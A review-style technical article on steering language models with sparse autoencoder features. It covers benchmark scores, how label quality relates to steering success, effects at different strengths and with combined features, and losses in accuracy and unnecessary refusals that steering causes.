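The better-matched features scored 0.157 on steering, against 0.165 for the original ones. They should have scored higher if wrong labels were the main reason for the misses. This is some of the strongest evidence that a feature can detect a concept well without being able to produce it. Wu and colleagues still partly blame the labels, which they say often describe single words or tokens and miss more abstract ideas. Replacing the feature does not fix this, because the list of concepts stays the same.

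### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that earlier evaluations had underrated the SAEs, and matched features to the tags on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law, physics and sports. They used SAEs at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B, with only about 10 features active per token.

The matching treats each feature as a simple detector. If a feature fires on more than a certain fraction of a post's tokens, the detector says that the post should have the tag. They try fractions from 5% to 95% and keep the one that works best. The quality of the match is an F1 score, which is high only if the detector finds most of the tagged posts and rarely picks out others. They adjust it so that each tag is treated as if it occurred in one post in a thousand:

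F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN), where w = 999 × p / (1 − p)

TP is the number of tagged posts the detector finds, FN the number it misses, FP the number of other posts it wrongly picks out, and p the real share of posts with the tag. Suppose 100 posts out of 10,000 have the tag "baseball", and a feature used as the detector finds 60 of them, misses 40, and wrongly picks out 20 others. Ordinary F1, with w equal to 1, is 120 / (120 + 20 + 40), or 0.67. Here p is 0.01 and w, the weight on each false positive, is about 10, so the adjusted score is 120 / (120 + 202 + 40), or 0.33.

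They then drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001 on Arad and colleagues' one-token steering test, and keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. For each pair, the steered model answers 20 instructions at 20 strengths. They use 15 of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to score it, and repeat this with different splits.

Steering did much better than in *AxBench*. On several forums, its average score matched the one Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA, although prompting still scored higher. On the concept rating alone, steering came close to prompting, so the labelled concept appeared nearly as clearly as when the model was prompted to include it. One model steered with an alcohol feature correctly translated "good evening" into French, then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept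 and 1.5 overall.

The match with LoRA is weak evidence that the two methods perform equally well, because the LoRA score comes from other layers and from Neuronpedia's concepts, which are harder. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on Neuronpedia's labels, so LoRA might well have scored higher too if it had been trained on the tags.

### Why the two results differ

Wu and colleagues state in *AxBench* that they select the steering strength "independently for every concept", and they multiply it by the feature's own maximum activation. Jørgensen and Hansen, who also chose a strength for each feature, are therefore mistaken in writing that *AxBench* used one strength for all of them. Their search differs in smaller ways. They used 15 instructions instead of five to choose the strength, tried 20 strengths instead of 14, and clamped instead of adding. The choice between clamping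 and adding is disputed separately.

These differences probably don't explain the gap, because when Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random Neuronpedia features under their own procedure, the scores were about as low as those in *AxBench*. The choice of features and labels must therefore account for most of the improvement.

Part of that improvement comes from choosing easier cases. *AxBench* starts with a concept and uses whatever feature matches it. The Stack Exchange method considers all possible pairs and keeps the 50 that fit best, so concepts without a good feature are never tested. Its detectors also have to fire on at least 5% of a post's tokens, which rules out features for single words and favours features for the subject of a whole text. Subject features are the ones that can reasonably be expected to make the model write about the labelled concept.

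In one comparison, the features Jørgensen and Hansen's method picked steered better than random features, even when both had Neuronpedia's original labels. Leaving out the output score made little difference, so the features that best fit a common tag were already more likely to have the expected effect. This gives some support to the view that labels can predict the effects of steering, if the labels are good enough.

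This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that replacing each feature with the best detector brought no gain. The two results are compatible if the concepts matter more than the detectors. The best detector for "statements about the nature and condition of entities" may be a poor way to produce such statements, while a feature that fires throughout posts about baseball gives the steered text an obvious subject.

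The better result may not be typical, for two reasons. First, the researchers tuned the method's settings to raise the concept rating in steered text, so the matching doesn't depend only on when features fire. They kept layer 17 and four of the forums out of the tuning, which is a reasonable safeguard. Second, they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well when they used the method with the Llama Scope SAEs, the combination Ronge and colleagues had used.

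### Features drawn at random from a small model

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, report a success rate for steering. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million parameters, and drew 300 features at random from each SAE. A language model wrote a label for each feature from the texts that activate it. They then steered with each feature on three prompts, adding 5 times its decoder direction each time. GPT-5.1 compared the steered text with unsteered text on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant that steering had not changed how the text related to the label. They counted a score of 4 or 5 as a success.

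With an ordinary SAE, 57 of 900 attempts succeeded (6.3%). The study focused on weight regularization, an extra penalty that discourages large weights during the SAE's training. This penalty left only 1,699 of the 16,384 features in use, and 72 of 555 attempts with 300 of those features succeeded (13.0%).

The doubling is partly due to which features were counted. All 300 features from the ordinary SAE received a usable label, but only 185 from the regularized one did, and only labelled features were used for steering. If the 115 features without a usable label count as failures, the rate for the regularized SAE is 72 out of 900, or 8.0%, which is close enough to the ordinary SAE's 6.3% that the difference could be chance. Regularization would therefore help little when choosing a feature at random, but more when choosing one that has a usable label.

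Even the 6.3% rate is hard to interpret. The model picks its words partly at random, so two texts from the same prompt will differ without any steering, and some will happen to be closer to the label. Jedryszek and Crook report no random-direction control to show how often this happens. The rate could also understate what steering can do, because they used one strength for every feature, and a push of 5 could be too weak for some and too strong for others. The results don't distinguish between the three causes of a miss. They show how often the simplest procedure works, in a model so small that its text is not very coherent even without steering.

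### Whether better labels go with better steering

The SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained did about as badly on the same scoring. Their average scores were 0.133 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.142 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.171 for Qwen-2.5-3B, which Wu and colleagues had not tested. By the same arithmetic, at most 13% to 17% of answers scored above zero, depending on the model. The low rate in the original benchmark is therefore not specific to Gemma Scope or its Neuronpedia labels.

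The accuracy of an SAE's labels correlated weakly with how well it steered, at about 0.30 overall. The correlation was 0.46 for Qwen, 0.31 for the larger Gemma model and 0.22 for the smaller one, and the 0.22 could be due to chance.

The measure of label quality may hide part of the relationship. A language model reads a feature's label and 14 short passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. Ten of the passages are random, and most features are inactive on most text, so a model that always answered "none" would usually be right about those ten and score about 71%. Good and bad labels therefore both score near the top of the scale, where noise would weaken any correlation.

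Wang and colleagues report a correlation of about −0.07 between label quality and the percentage by which selecting the most influential features improved the SAE's steering score. An SAE that already steered well has less room to improve in percentage terms, so label quality could still correlate with how well the selected features steer.

The choice of features affected the score more than the quality of the labels did, raising it from 0.142 to 0.289 for Gemma-2-9B and from 0.171 to 0.399 for Qwen. Even at 0.399, at least 60% of the answers scored zero, so a feature that influences the output does not necessarily have the labelled effect.

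Wang and colleagues tried six strengths for each feature, so a badly chosen strength is a less likely cause of the misses. They compared label quality only between whole SAEs, though, so their results don't show whether a bad label caused any particular miss. Jedryszek and Crook compared individual features and found an even weaker connection, which makes a high label score a very poor guide to which feature will steer. The correlation between a label's accuracy and steering success was 0.06 for the ordinary SAE, which could be chance, and 0.14 for the regularized one. They used a single fixed strength, which probably made the connection harder to detect.

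### Mistakes by the judge

Some of the misses may be successes that the judge failed to recognise. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that had received a 0 for the concept although the concept was there, or something very close to it:

- With a feature for ornithology, the model wrote that Walt Disney began life as a plain, "mousey-looking bird" and grew up among finches and sparrows.
- With a feature for cavalry, it explained the ambiguous sentence "The chicken is ready to eat" by first describing a hungry horse.
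- With a feature for Spain, it wrote an example of computer code with a comment in Spanish.

The judge may have read the labels literally, treating birds as distinct from the study of birds and a horse as distinct from cavalry. A person checking whether the label predicted the effect would probably accept the first example and might argue about the other two.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, text steered towards "positive sentiments" describes sunshine, laughter and picnics but scores 0 for the concept. It scores 2 for relevance to natural selection, which it never mentions. The example printed just before it has the same ratings, so this could be a copying error rather than a mistake by the judge.

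Macocco and colleagues rated about 1,200 answers without knowing which method had produced them, then compared their ratings with those of a model judge using criteria adapted from *AxBench*. Agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.78 for the presence of the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the instruction. In 176 cases, the judge gave full marks for following the instruction and the human rater gave 1. Most of these answers were like one that responded to "Explain a belief" by defining the word "belief", which the human raters thought missed the point.

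Other checks of the concept rating give similar results. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between a judge and human raters on 432 answers. Agreement was 0.95 for narrowly defined concepts and 0.83 to 0.84 for broad ones, so a judge is likely to be less reliable on Neuronpedia's vaguer labels. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports agreement of about 0.70 between GPT-4o mini and one human rater on 50 steered outputs, half of them from *AxBench*. In a small trial by Jørgensen and Hansen, Danish students tended to give higher scores than GPT-4o mini on some ratings, but the researchers found no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another.

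Because the overall score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, an answer that deserves 2 on all three scores 0 if the judge overlooks the concept, whereas a mistaken 1 would only reduce the score to 1.5. Still, such mistakes would have to be extremely common to explain the low scores of SAE features. For their true average to equal LoRA's 0.615, the judge would have had to miss almost three-quarters of the successes from steering and none of those from LoRA. In the check by Macocco and colleagues, the judge and the human rater differed by two points on the concept rating in about 5% of answers. Errors at that rate could reverse the order of two methods with similar scores, such as SAE features and difference-in-means, but they could not close the gap between SAE features and fine-tuning or prompting.

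## How the effect changes with strength and with several features at once

As experimenters steer a feature more strongly, the effect its label names often appears, peaks and then vanishes as the text becomes incoherent. Sometimes a different effect replaces it along the way. Researchers found this in small open models by raising the strength in steps and scoring many answers at each step. They were testing whether the labelled effect grows with strength, and whether it grows further when several features with the same label are steered together, as one would expect if each label named a single effect.

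### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Louapre found his feature by searching Neuronpedia for the Eiffel Tower. Layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, near the middle of the model's 32 layers, had only one clear match, and the texts that activated it most were all about the tower. The tokens its direction raises most, according to the logit lens, looked unrelated and included "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage". A researcher who picked features by those tokens would have rejected this one, although it steers the model towards the tower. This supports the suspicion that the logit lens underrates features in the middle layers.

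He added multiples of the decoder direction, which has length one, so his strength is the length of the push. Residual vectors in layer 15 are typically about 15 long, and he searched between zero and roughly that length. At each strength the model answered 50 everyday instructions, and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, rated the answers on the three *AxBench* scales. The ratings fell into three ranges:

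- Below 5, the model behaved almost as if unsteered and never mentioned the tower.
- Between 5 and 10, the tower appeared more often, while fluency and relevance dropped abruptly, mostly at strengths of 7 to 9.
- Above 10, the tower disappeared again and the model repeated fragments such as "E E E E E".

In *AxBench*, the harmonic mean of the three ratings was highest at a steering strength of 8.5, where the average ratings were about 0.75 for the concept, 1.5 for relevance and 1.0 for fluency. The harmonic mean was only about 0.45, lower than you would expect from those averages, because an answer that scores zero on any one scale scores zero overall. The curve was noisy even with 50 answers per point, so 8.5 is only a rough optimum.

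Louapre then compared this setting with a system prompt that told the unsteered model to mention the tower in every response. On 400 other instructions, steering scored 0.44 and prompting scored 1.67. A score of 0.44 means between 22% and 44% of the steered answers mentioned the tower, addressed the instruction and were readable. Fluency dropped the most, to 0.78 against 1.55 for prompting.

Answers on the right subject can still be garbled. In AI Weirdness' *Get working on your April Fools Eiffel Tower*, the steered Llama described its physical form as tower-like and about 50 metres high, while the real Eiffel Tower is about 330 metres high.

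Other features show a similar rise and fall. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that as steering towards refusal was strengthened, Qwen3 models first refused more unsafe requests, but at high strengths refusals fell to nearly zero. Someone who tested only a high strength might conclude that the feature was unrelated to refusal.

### Clamping against adding

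Louapre compared clamping and adding at the same strength, 8.5, and found that clamping worked better, the opposite of the result in *AxBench*.

Adding and clamping differ only where a feature is already active. This feature is active on about 0.007% of tokens, so the methods differ mainly when the model has just written about the tower. If the feature is then active at 4, adding raises it to 12.5, in the range where Llama produced gibberish, while clamping holds it at 8.5. Louapre suggests this as one possible reason for the improvement.

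Louapre also suggests that the model activates "suppressor" features that work against the steering, and that clamping overcomes them, though he regards this as unconfirmed. Clamping the SAE's activation could not overcome them, because the encoder gives zero however far the residual vector points away from the feature, and the method would still add 8.5. Clamping the vector's whole component along the feature direction could, because that component can be negative.

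A result from one landmark feature in one model does not outweigh an average over many concepts, and the difference may come from the model, the SAE or the concept. Other evidence suggests that the choice between clamping and adding matters less than which feature is used. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped random Neuronpedia features, which scored about as badly as those Wu and colleagues steered by adding.

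Louapre further improved fluency by making the model choose its words less randomly and penalising words it had already used. These changes to the sampling settings reduced repetition without removing mentions of the tower. Wu and colleagues had decided against such a penalty because ordinary users seldom set one. Some of the incoherence in steering experiments therefore depends on how the experimenters sample the text.

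### A feature with two effects

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen object that checking a label at one typical strength fills in only one cell of a larger table, which they call a steering grid. Its columns are steering strengths, and each row is a single feature, several features together, or a random direction to steer with. They filled in the grid for features in layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B that were most active when the model answered introspective questions such as "what fascinates you?"

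One of these features was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because many of the texts that activate it most open with the model denying that it has thoughts or emotions. They asked eight questions about the model's identity, took 12 answers to each at five strengths, and searched the answers for ten kinds of disclaimer, such as "as an AI". They also varied the strength of two other features on a mix of introspective and practical prompts, and counted answers that contained words such as "consciousness" or "existence".

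| Feature's label | Counted in the answers | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI self-disclaimer | disclaimers | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| humans creating art | philosophical words | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| metaphysical questions | philosophical words | 2.8% | 18.1% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 1.4% |

Steering strengths are given as vector lengths; for comparison, Qwen's residual vectors had an average length of 1577 on the prompts. Turning the disclaimer feature down removed the disclaimers, as its label suggests. Turning it up also made them rarer, although the label suggests they should have stayed or increased. Asked "Are you sentient?" at +500, the model wrote that it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". Introspective words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per hundred. Disclaimers also became rarer in both directions on eight introspective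 questions that were not used to choose the features.

The other two features show why a peak at a middle strength is not enough to establish a change of effect. The art feature's effect rose steadily with strength, apart from a small drop at the highest setting. The metaphysics feature seems to lose its effect at +1000, but 88.9% of the answers at that strength were word loops or jumbled tokens, so the philosophical words disappeared along with the rest of the coherent text.

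Steering with the disclaimer feature came closer to this breakdown than the percentages indicate. At +500, only 12 of 96 answers had no repeated five-word sequences and a reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. At +1000, none did. The contemplative voice does appear, but Qwen sustained it fluently in only a minority of answers, and the 0% at +1000 mostly reflects broken text.

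A Gemma-2-2B feature with a similar label gives a cleaner example. Steering it to −200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written in a collective "we" from 5.6% to 100%. The text was as varied as normal. The drop in disclaimers was expected from the label, but the "we" was not. It is better described as a side effect than as a replacement for disclaimers, because the answers that still had disclaimers also used "we".

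The effect on Qwen may also have been surprising partly because the feature was poorly labelled. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had two runs of Claude Opus 4.7 relabel the disclaimer feature from its four most activating texts. Both runs described introspective reflection, which is close to what the model wrote at +500, and neither mentioned disclaimers. When given the steered answers instead, both runs described the feature as an introspective framing "applied indiscriminately to any topic". It is harder to infer from the activating texts that the framing would apply to any topic, because the feature's top texts were all answers to introspective questions.

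### Damage that the usual checks miss

Researchers often check steered text with simple rules. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen started with a detector that flags an answer if it is shorter than 20 characters, repeats one word six times in a row, or repeats one character 21 times. An answer that repeats the same few phrases over and over passes all three rules.

They therefore also measured vocabulary, dividing the number of different words in an answer by its total number of words and comparing this ratio with the ratio for unsteered answers. When they turned up three Qwen features together, the detector flagged none of the answers to practical questions, although the vocabulary ratio had fallen to 35% of its unsteered value.

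Checking steered text by how well the unsteered model predicts it can be worse than no check, because repetitive text is easy to predict and scores well, while a fluent answer in a new voice scores badly. Louapre's count of repeated three-word sequences is a better check, and had a correlation of −0.9 with the judge's fluency ratings.

This problem also undermined a search for more features that change their effect as steering gets stronger. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested the 50 top-ranked Qwen features at a range of strengths, generating 12,000 answers. They decided beforehand that a feature would count only if the words typical of its own texts became at least 30 percentage points rarer than at their peak, while the answers still passed the detector and did not become too surprising to the unsteered model. One feature met this rule, but they rejected it because its answers were single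 words separated by commas. Another 11 features broke down, and 38 responded steadily or hardly at all.

The disclaimer feature itself did not meet the rule, because the words typical of its texts became more common at +500. A looser search compared whole vocabularies and found the ten sets of answers that changed most, but all ten were judged degenerate in blind checks.

The null result is weak evidence that such changes are rare. By the time a push was strong enough to change Qwen's style, the vocabulary ratio had already dropped to between 16% and 46% of normal, so there was no fluent range in which a second effect could appear. Gemma and Llama kept their normal vocabulary variety at the strengths where their styles changed, but nobody has run the 50-feature search on them. For these reasons, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't estimate how often a label misses a second effect.

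Steering affects a single number, such as the probability of an answer, more regularly than it affects the text as a whole. As the strength increases, that probability can keep moving in the same direction while the text goes through several styles. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, the gradient correctly predicted whether steering would raise or lower the probability of a right answer for 753 of 756 feature-task pairs at a strength of 2 standard deviations of the feature's activation, and for 712 at 10.

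### Suppressing three features together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also combined the disclaimer feature with two others from Qwen, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". Turning any one of them down to −500 left practical answers intact. With two turned down, recipes and instructions for changing a tyre mostly stayed readable, but an explanation of a car engine did not. Turning all three down to −500 produced a recipe headed "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY", with quantities such as "Vc. 100+". It kept the layout of a recipe, but codes and invented words replaced the content.

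The three labels give no reason to expect damage to a soup recipe. The researchers interpret the result to mean that the model needs some direction that carries content to fill in a text, and that any of the three can substitute for the others.

There is a simpler explanation to rule out first, because three pushes make a longer push than one. The length of a sum of three vectors of length one depends on the cosines between them:

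length = √(3 + 2(−0.02 + 0.24 + 0.11)) ≈ 1.91

Three pushes of 500 therefore amount to a single push of about 955, so the fair comparison is with one feature at −1000. At that strength, the philosophy feature alone produced placeholder codes in 1 of 90 answers, while the three features together produced them in 7 of 72. This favours the joint explanation, but the 95% intervals overlap slightly.

The joint explanation fits Llama-3.1-8B less well. The detector flagged 20.8% of practical answers after three features were turned down, and 12.5% after one of them was turned down with a push of the same length. The loss of vocabulary was similar in both cases. The extra damage in this model seems to come mostly from the length of the push.

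They also tried five other sets of three features, all active on practical text and matched for combined length. None of the 360 answers contained the codes. But the detector flagged between 8.3% and 54.2% of each set's answers, compared with 4.2% for the original three features.

### A random push of the same size

Pushes of the same length can disturb a vector by different amounts, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also measured the change in the residual vector. They steered Qwen along 50 random directions at −1000, which changed the vector's length and direction about as much as the feature pushes did. They then searched all the answers for placeholder codes.

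| Push | New length ÷ old | Cosine with the original | Answers with codes | Flagged by the detector | Vocabulary, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| three features, −500 each | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 56% |
| philosophy feature, −1000 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 65% |
| random directions, −1000 | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 65% |

The codes appeared in 9.7% of the joint answers and 0.25% of the random ones, and the intervals are far apart. On the recipe prompt alone, they appeared in 4 of 12 joint answers and 2 of 400 random ones. Three of the six random cases were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". The placeholder text therefore depends on which directions the experimenters push, and the size of the disturbance cannot explain it.

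Random pushes reduced vocabulary about as much as the philosophy feature did, and the detector flagged them twice as often as the three features, so the control does not show that random pushes are safe. The search for codes is also more likely to find damage in the joint condition, because it looks for exactly the kind of text the joint answers contained. The result is good evidence that the features and random pushes do different kinds of damage, but on Qwen it is not evidence that the features did more damage overall.

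Turning up three Gemma features made the detector flag 58.3% of practical answers, compared with 1.7% for random pushes of the same length. On Llama, turning features down damaged 12.5% to 20.8% of practical answers, while the detector flagged none of the 120 answers under a matched random push. Gemma showed the damage most clearly when the features went up, Qwen when they went down, and Llama in both directions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had tried to predict the direction from how saturated each model's normal answers were, and were right for one of the three models.

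### Whether separate effects add up

If features act independently, an experimenter could measure each one alone and add the results. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this with 16 features that *CorrSteer* had selected for raising accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used Llama 3.1 8B, with one feature in each of 16 layers. Of the 65,536 possible combinations, they tried 1,024 and measured the accuracy of each on 1,400 questions. For a set S of steered features, they fitted two predictions:

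additive: θ₀ + Σᵢ θᵢ

pairwise: θ₀ + Σᵢ θᵢ + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ θᵢⱼ

The sums run over the features and pairs of features in S. The number θᵢⱼ is how much the effect of steering with both i and j differs from the sum of their separate effects. They fitted the numbers on half of the combinations and tested them on the rest. The additive prediction accounted for about 36% of the variation in accuracy, and including pairs raised this to about 61%. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.78. This test favors the additive prediction, because its numbers were fitted to combinations of features. Effects measured one feature at a time would probably predict worse.

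Adding up the features' individual effects predicts their combined effect much better when the changes are smaller. When Ma and colleagues removed features that were already active on a prompt, at their natural strength and in a single layer, the additive prediction ranked the combinations almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.98. Removing only half of each feature's contribution brought the combined effects even closer to the sum of the individual effects in eight of nine settings. The steering experiment also differs from this one in that it spans many layers and scores whole sets of questions. But both results fit the pattern from the single-feature sweeps, in which effects become less predictable as steering moves the model further from its normal state.

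### Several features for one concept

Louapre hoped that steering with more Eiffel Tower features would bring the tower into more answers. He found 19 across seven layers and kept the eight in layers 11 to 23. A full search over eight strengths would have taken too much compute, so he used an automated search that chose each new setting based on the results of earlier trials. Steering with two or eight features made the answers a little more fluent and relevant, but slightly fewer mentioned the tower, and the overall score barely improved.

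He suggests that the search may have missed the best setting, or that the features duplicate one another. Duplication is plausible because a vector added at layer 15 stays in the residual stream and reaches layers 19 and 23. The features he compared in layers 15 and 19 also shared several of their top texts.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) reports gains from steering with groups of similar features. Earlier methods score every feature by the difference between a model's activations on good and bad examples of a task, then add the top 100 to 1,500 features together in one vector. Liu and colleagues observed that performance stops improving, and sometimes falls, as this number grows. They also found that SAEs often split one concept into several similar features, some of which score poorly. Their method goes down the ranking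 and includes, with each high-scoring feature, the features whose directions are closest to it, giving less weight to less similar ones. The total number of features stays the same.

They tested the new method on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B with three tasks: answering from a supplied text that contradicts what the model learned in training, writing positive film reviews, and avoiding toxic language. Combined with four existing ways of scoring features, this made 24 comparisons. The new method did better in all of them, by a median of about 1.2 percentage points.

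The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3% non-toxic text on Llama, needs some caution because gibberish counts as non-toxic. With more features, the model stopped producing meaningful text, so the experiment used only 100. Fluency did not fall with that number.

Their gain and Louapre's disappointing result can both hold because the comparisons differ. Louapre compared one feature with several, while Liu and colleagues compared one large group with a better-chosen group of the same size. When Liu and colleagues used ten times as many features, toxicity control on Gemma got worse with all four scoring methods, which agrees with Louapre. The goals also differ. A single feature can represent the Eiffel Tower, but no single feature is likely to cover everything that makes text toxic, so leaving out a neighbouring feature matters more for toxicity control. Noise in Louapre's scores could also have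 hidden a gain of only one or two points.

*Look Before You Steer* reports that a feature with many close neighbours (features with similar directions) reaches a set level of refusal at a much smaller coefficient than an isolated one. Steering along one feature's direction also moves the activation vector along its neighbours' directions, in proportion to the cosine between them, so it amounts to steering weakly with the whole group.

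Labels would be a poor guide to these groups. Among the neighbours Liu and colleagues list for Gemma, "expressions of strong frustration or anger" and "profanity and strong negative emotions" have clearly related labels and a cosine of 0.20. The closest pair on the list, with a cosine of 0.54, is "differing perspectives and values in relationships" and "women's health issues in the workplace", whose labels seem less related.

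## What steering costs in accuracy and usefulness

Steering can produce the behaviour that a feature's label describes, in readable sentences, and still make the model worse at other tasks. The *AxBench* scores don't measure this loss, because the judge does not check whether an answer is true. Researchers measure it by testing the steered model on questions that have right answers and are unrelated to the feature. Anthropic did this with Claude 3 Sonnet and found a range of steering strengths that mostly preserved accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test. Later studies of open models found larger losses.

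### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse more harmful requests without any retraining. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the sixth layer. Because they doubted that labels predict the effects of steering, they searched for a refusal feature by testing candidates:

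1. They gave the model one plainly harmful request, for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and it refused.
2. They collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal.
3. They clamped each feature in turn to an activation of 12 and counted refusals on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a set of harmful and harmless requests, some of them disguised as role play.

Without steering, the model refused 57.5% of the harmful prompts in this sample. Steering with feature 22373 raised the rate to 97% and feature 20528 raised it to 84%, but none of the other 50 features raised it above 71%. All 52 had been active during a refusal, yet 39 left the rate about the same or lowered it, so a feature's activity during a refusal was a poor predictor of whether steering with it would increase refusals.

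They then tested feature 22373 more widely. XSTest includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems. The last column gives results for the unsteered model with a system prompt telling it to be responsible and avoid harmful content.

| | Unsteered | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | System prompt |
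|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, Wild Guard | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Harmful requests refused, XSTest | 90.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| Harmless requests refused, Wild Guard | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 55.2% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 67.2% |
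| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Steering with the feature had the effect the researchers chose it for. It also made the model harder to persuade over a long conversation, reducing the average success rate of such attempts from 55.9% to 32.6% at the higher strength. The system prompt did slightly better on that test, at 29.4%, and barely lowered accuracy on the three benchmarks.

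Steering did not make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones on Wild Guard. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was 52 points without steering, 50 points at a clamp of 10 and 28 points at 12. Steering made the model more likely to refuse both kinds of request, and once it was refusing nearly all the harmful ones, most of the extra refusals were of harmless ones.

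A rise in unnecessary refusals is an expected side effect of steering with a refusal feature. The fall in accuracy is more surprising, because refusals do not explain it. O'Brien and colleagues found no case of the steered model refusing a benchmark question. The SAE itself was not responsible either, since replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, without steering, lowered accuracy by about two points on MMLU and not at all on the other two tests.

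Steering lowered accuracy in all 57 MMLU subjects. High school world history fell from 81% to 27%, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. College mathematics fell only from 35% to 30%, but the model had little accuracy to lose there. On GSM8K, where it started at 82.5%, it lost more than half its right answers. One problem asks how many flats are empty in a building of 15 floors with eight flats on each, if three-quarters are occupied. The correct answer is 30, but the steered model answered 270, although the building has only 120 flats.

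Part of the drop in MMLU accuracy may come from a bias toward one answer letter rather than from lost knowledge. The steered model chose C far more often than any other letter, although the correct answers were spread about evenly across the four. A model that always chose C would score about 25%. This bias cannot explain the errors on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers.

To check whether the losses reflect a conflict between safety and ability, O'Brien and colleagues steered with another of the 52 features, which makes the model discuss Western philosophy. In some tests, accuracy fell further than with the refusal feature, so features unrelated to safety can also cause the damage. They did not test random directions as a control. *CorrSteer* selects features whose activations track correct answers. In a related test on Gemma-2-2B, these features raised MMLU accuracy slightly, while randomly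 chosen features lowered it to 6.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The damage appears to depend on the choice of features as well as the steering strength.

### Auto Steer and fourteen behaviours

The Phi-3 experiments used one or two hand-picked features. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, an automatic tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user types a request such as "be funny", and the tool generates examples that do and do not show the behaviour, finds the SAE features that distinguish them, and works out a value for each feature. The user does not have to read a label or choose a strength, so the paper tests a whole steering procedure.

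The experiment tested 14 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were styles, such as humorous, concise or professional, and four were related to safety, such as persuasive or misleading. For each behaviour, the models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and wrote out their reasoning. GPT-4o mini rated each answer from 1 to 5 on the behaviour and on coherence. Answers that didn't give a choice in the required format counted as wrong.

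| | Unsteered | Prompted | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B: coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B: accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B: behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B: coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B: accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

The headline result is that the smaller model's accuracy was 46% with steering, compared with 66% with prompting. Relative to the unsteered models, steering lowered accuracy by about 18 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger.

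Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. By their own measure, though, prompting raised the behaviour score by only 0.20 on the smaller model and 0.02 on the larger, and a method that changes behaviour so little can easily preserve accuracy. The averages also include behaviours that exam answers already show, such as being professional, which scored 4.9 with no intervention. In those cases neither method had much room to improve the score, and steering usually did less harm.

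The effect of steering is clearer for behaviours that exam answers normally lack. Unsteered answers scored about 1 for being humorous, emotional or motivational, and Auto Steer typically raised these scores to between 4 and 5. On the smaller model, humorous steering cut accuracy to 32.2% and emotional steering to 33.3%. Surprisingly, the worst result came from the request to be educational, which cut accuracy from 66.1% to 24.7%, about the level of guessing. On the 70B model, the lowest accuracy was 36.3%, with motivational steering.

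The high behaviour scores also need some caution. Answers steered to be humorous averaged 1.4 for coherence, on a scale where 1 covers random words and text that ignores the question. Many answers that made little sense must have scored high for humour. The harmonic mean in *AxBench* would have lowered their overall scores, but here humour and coherence are rated separately.

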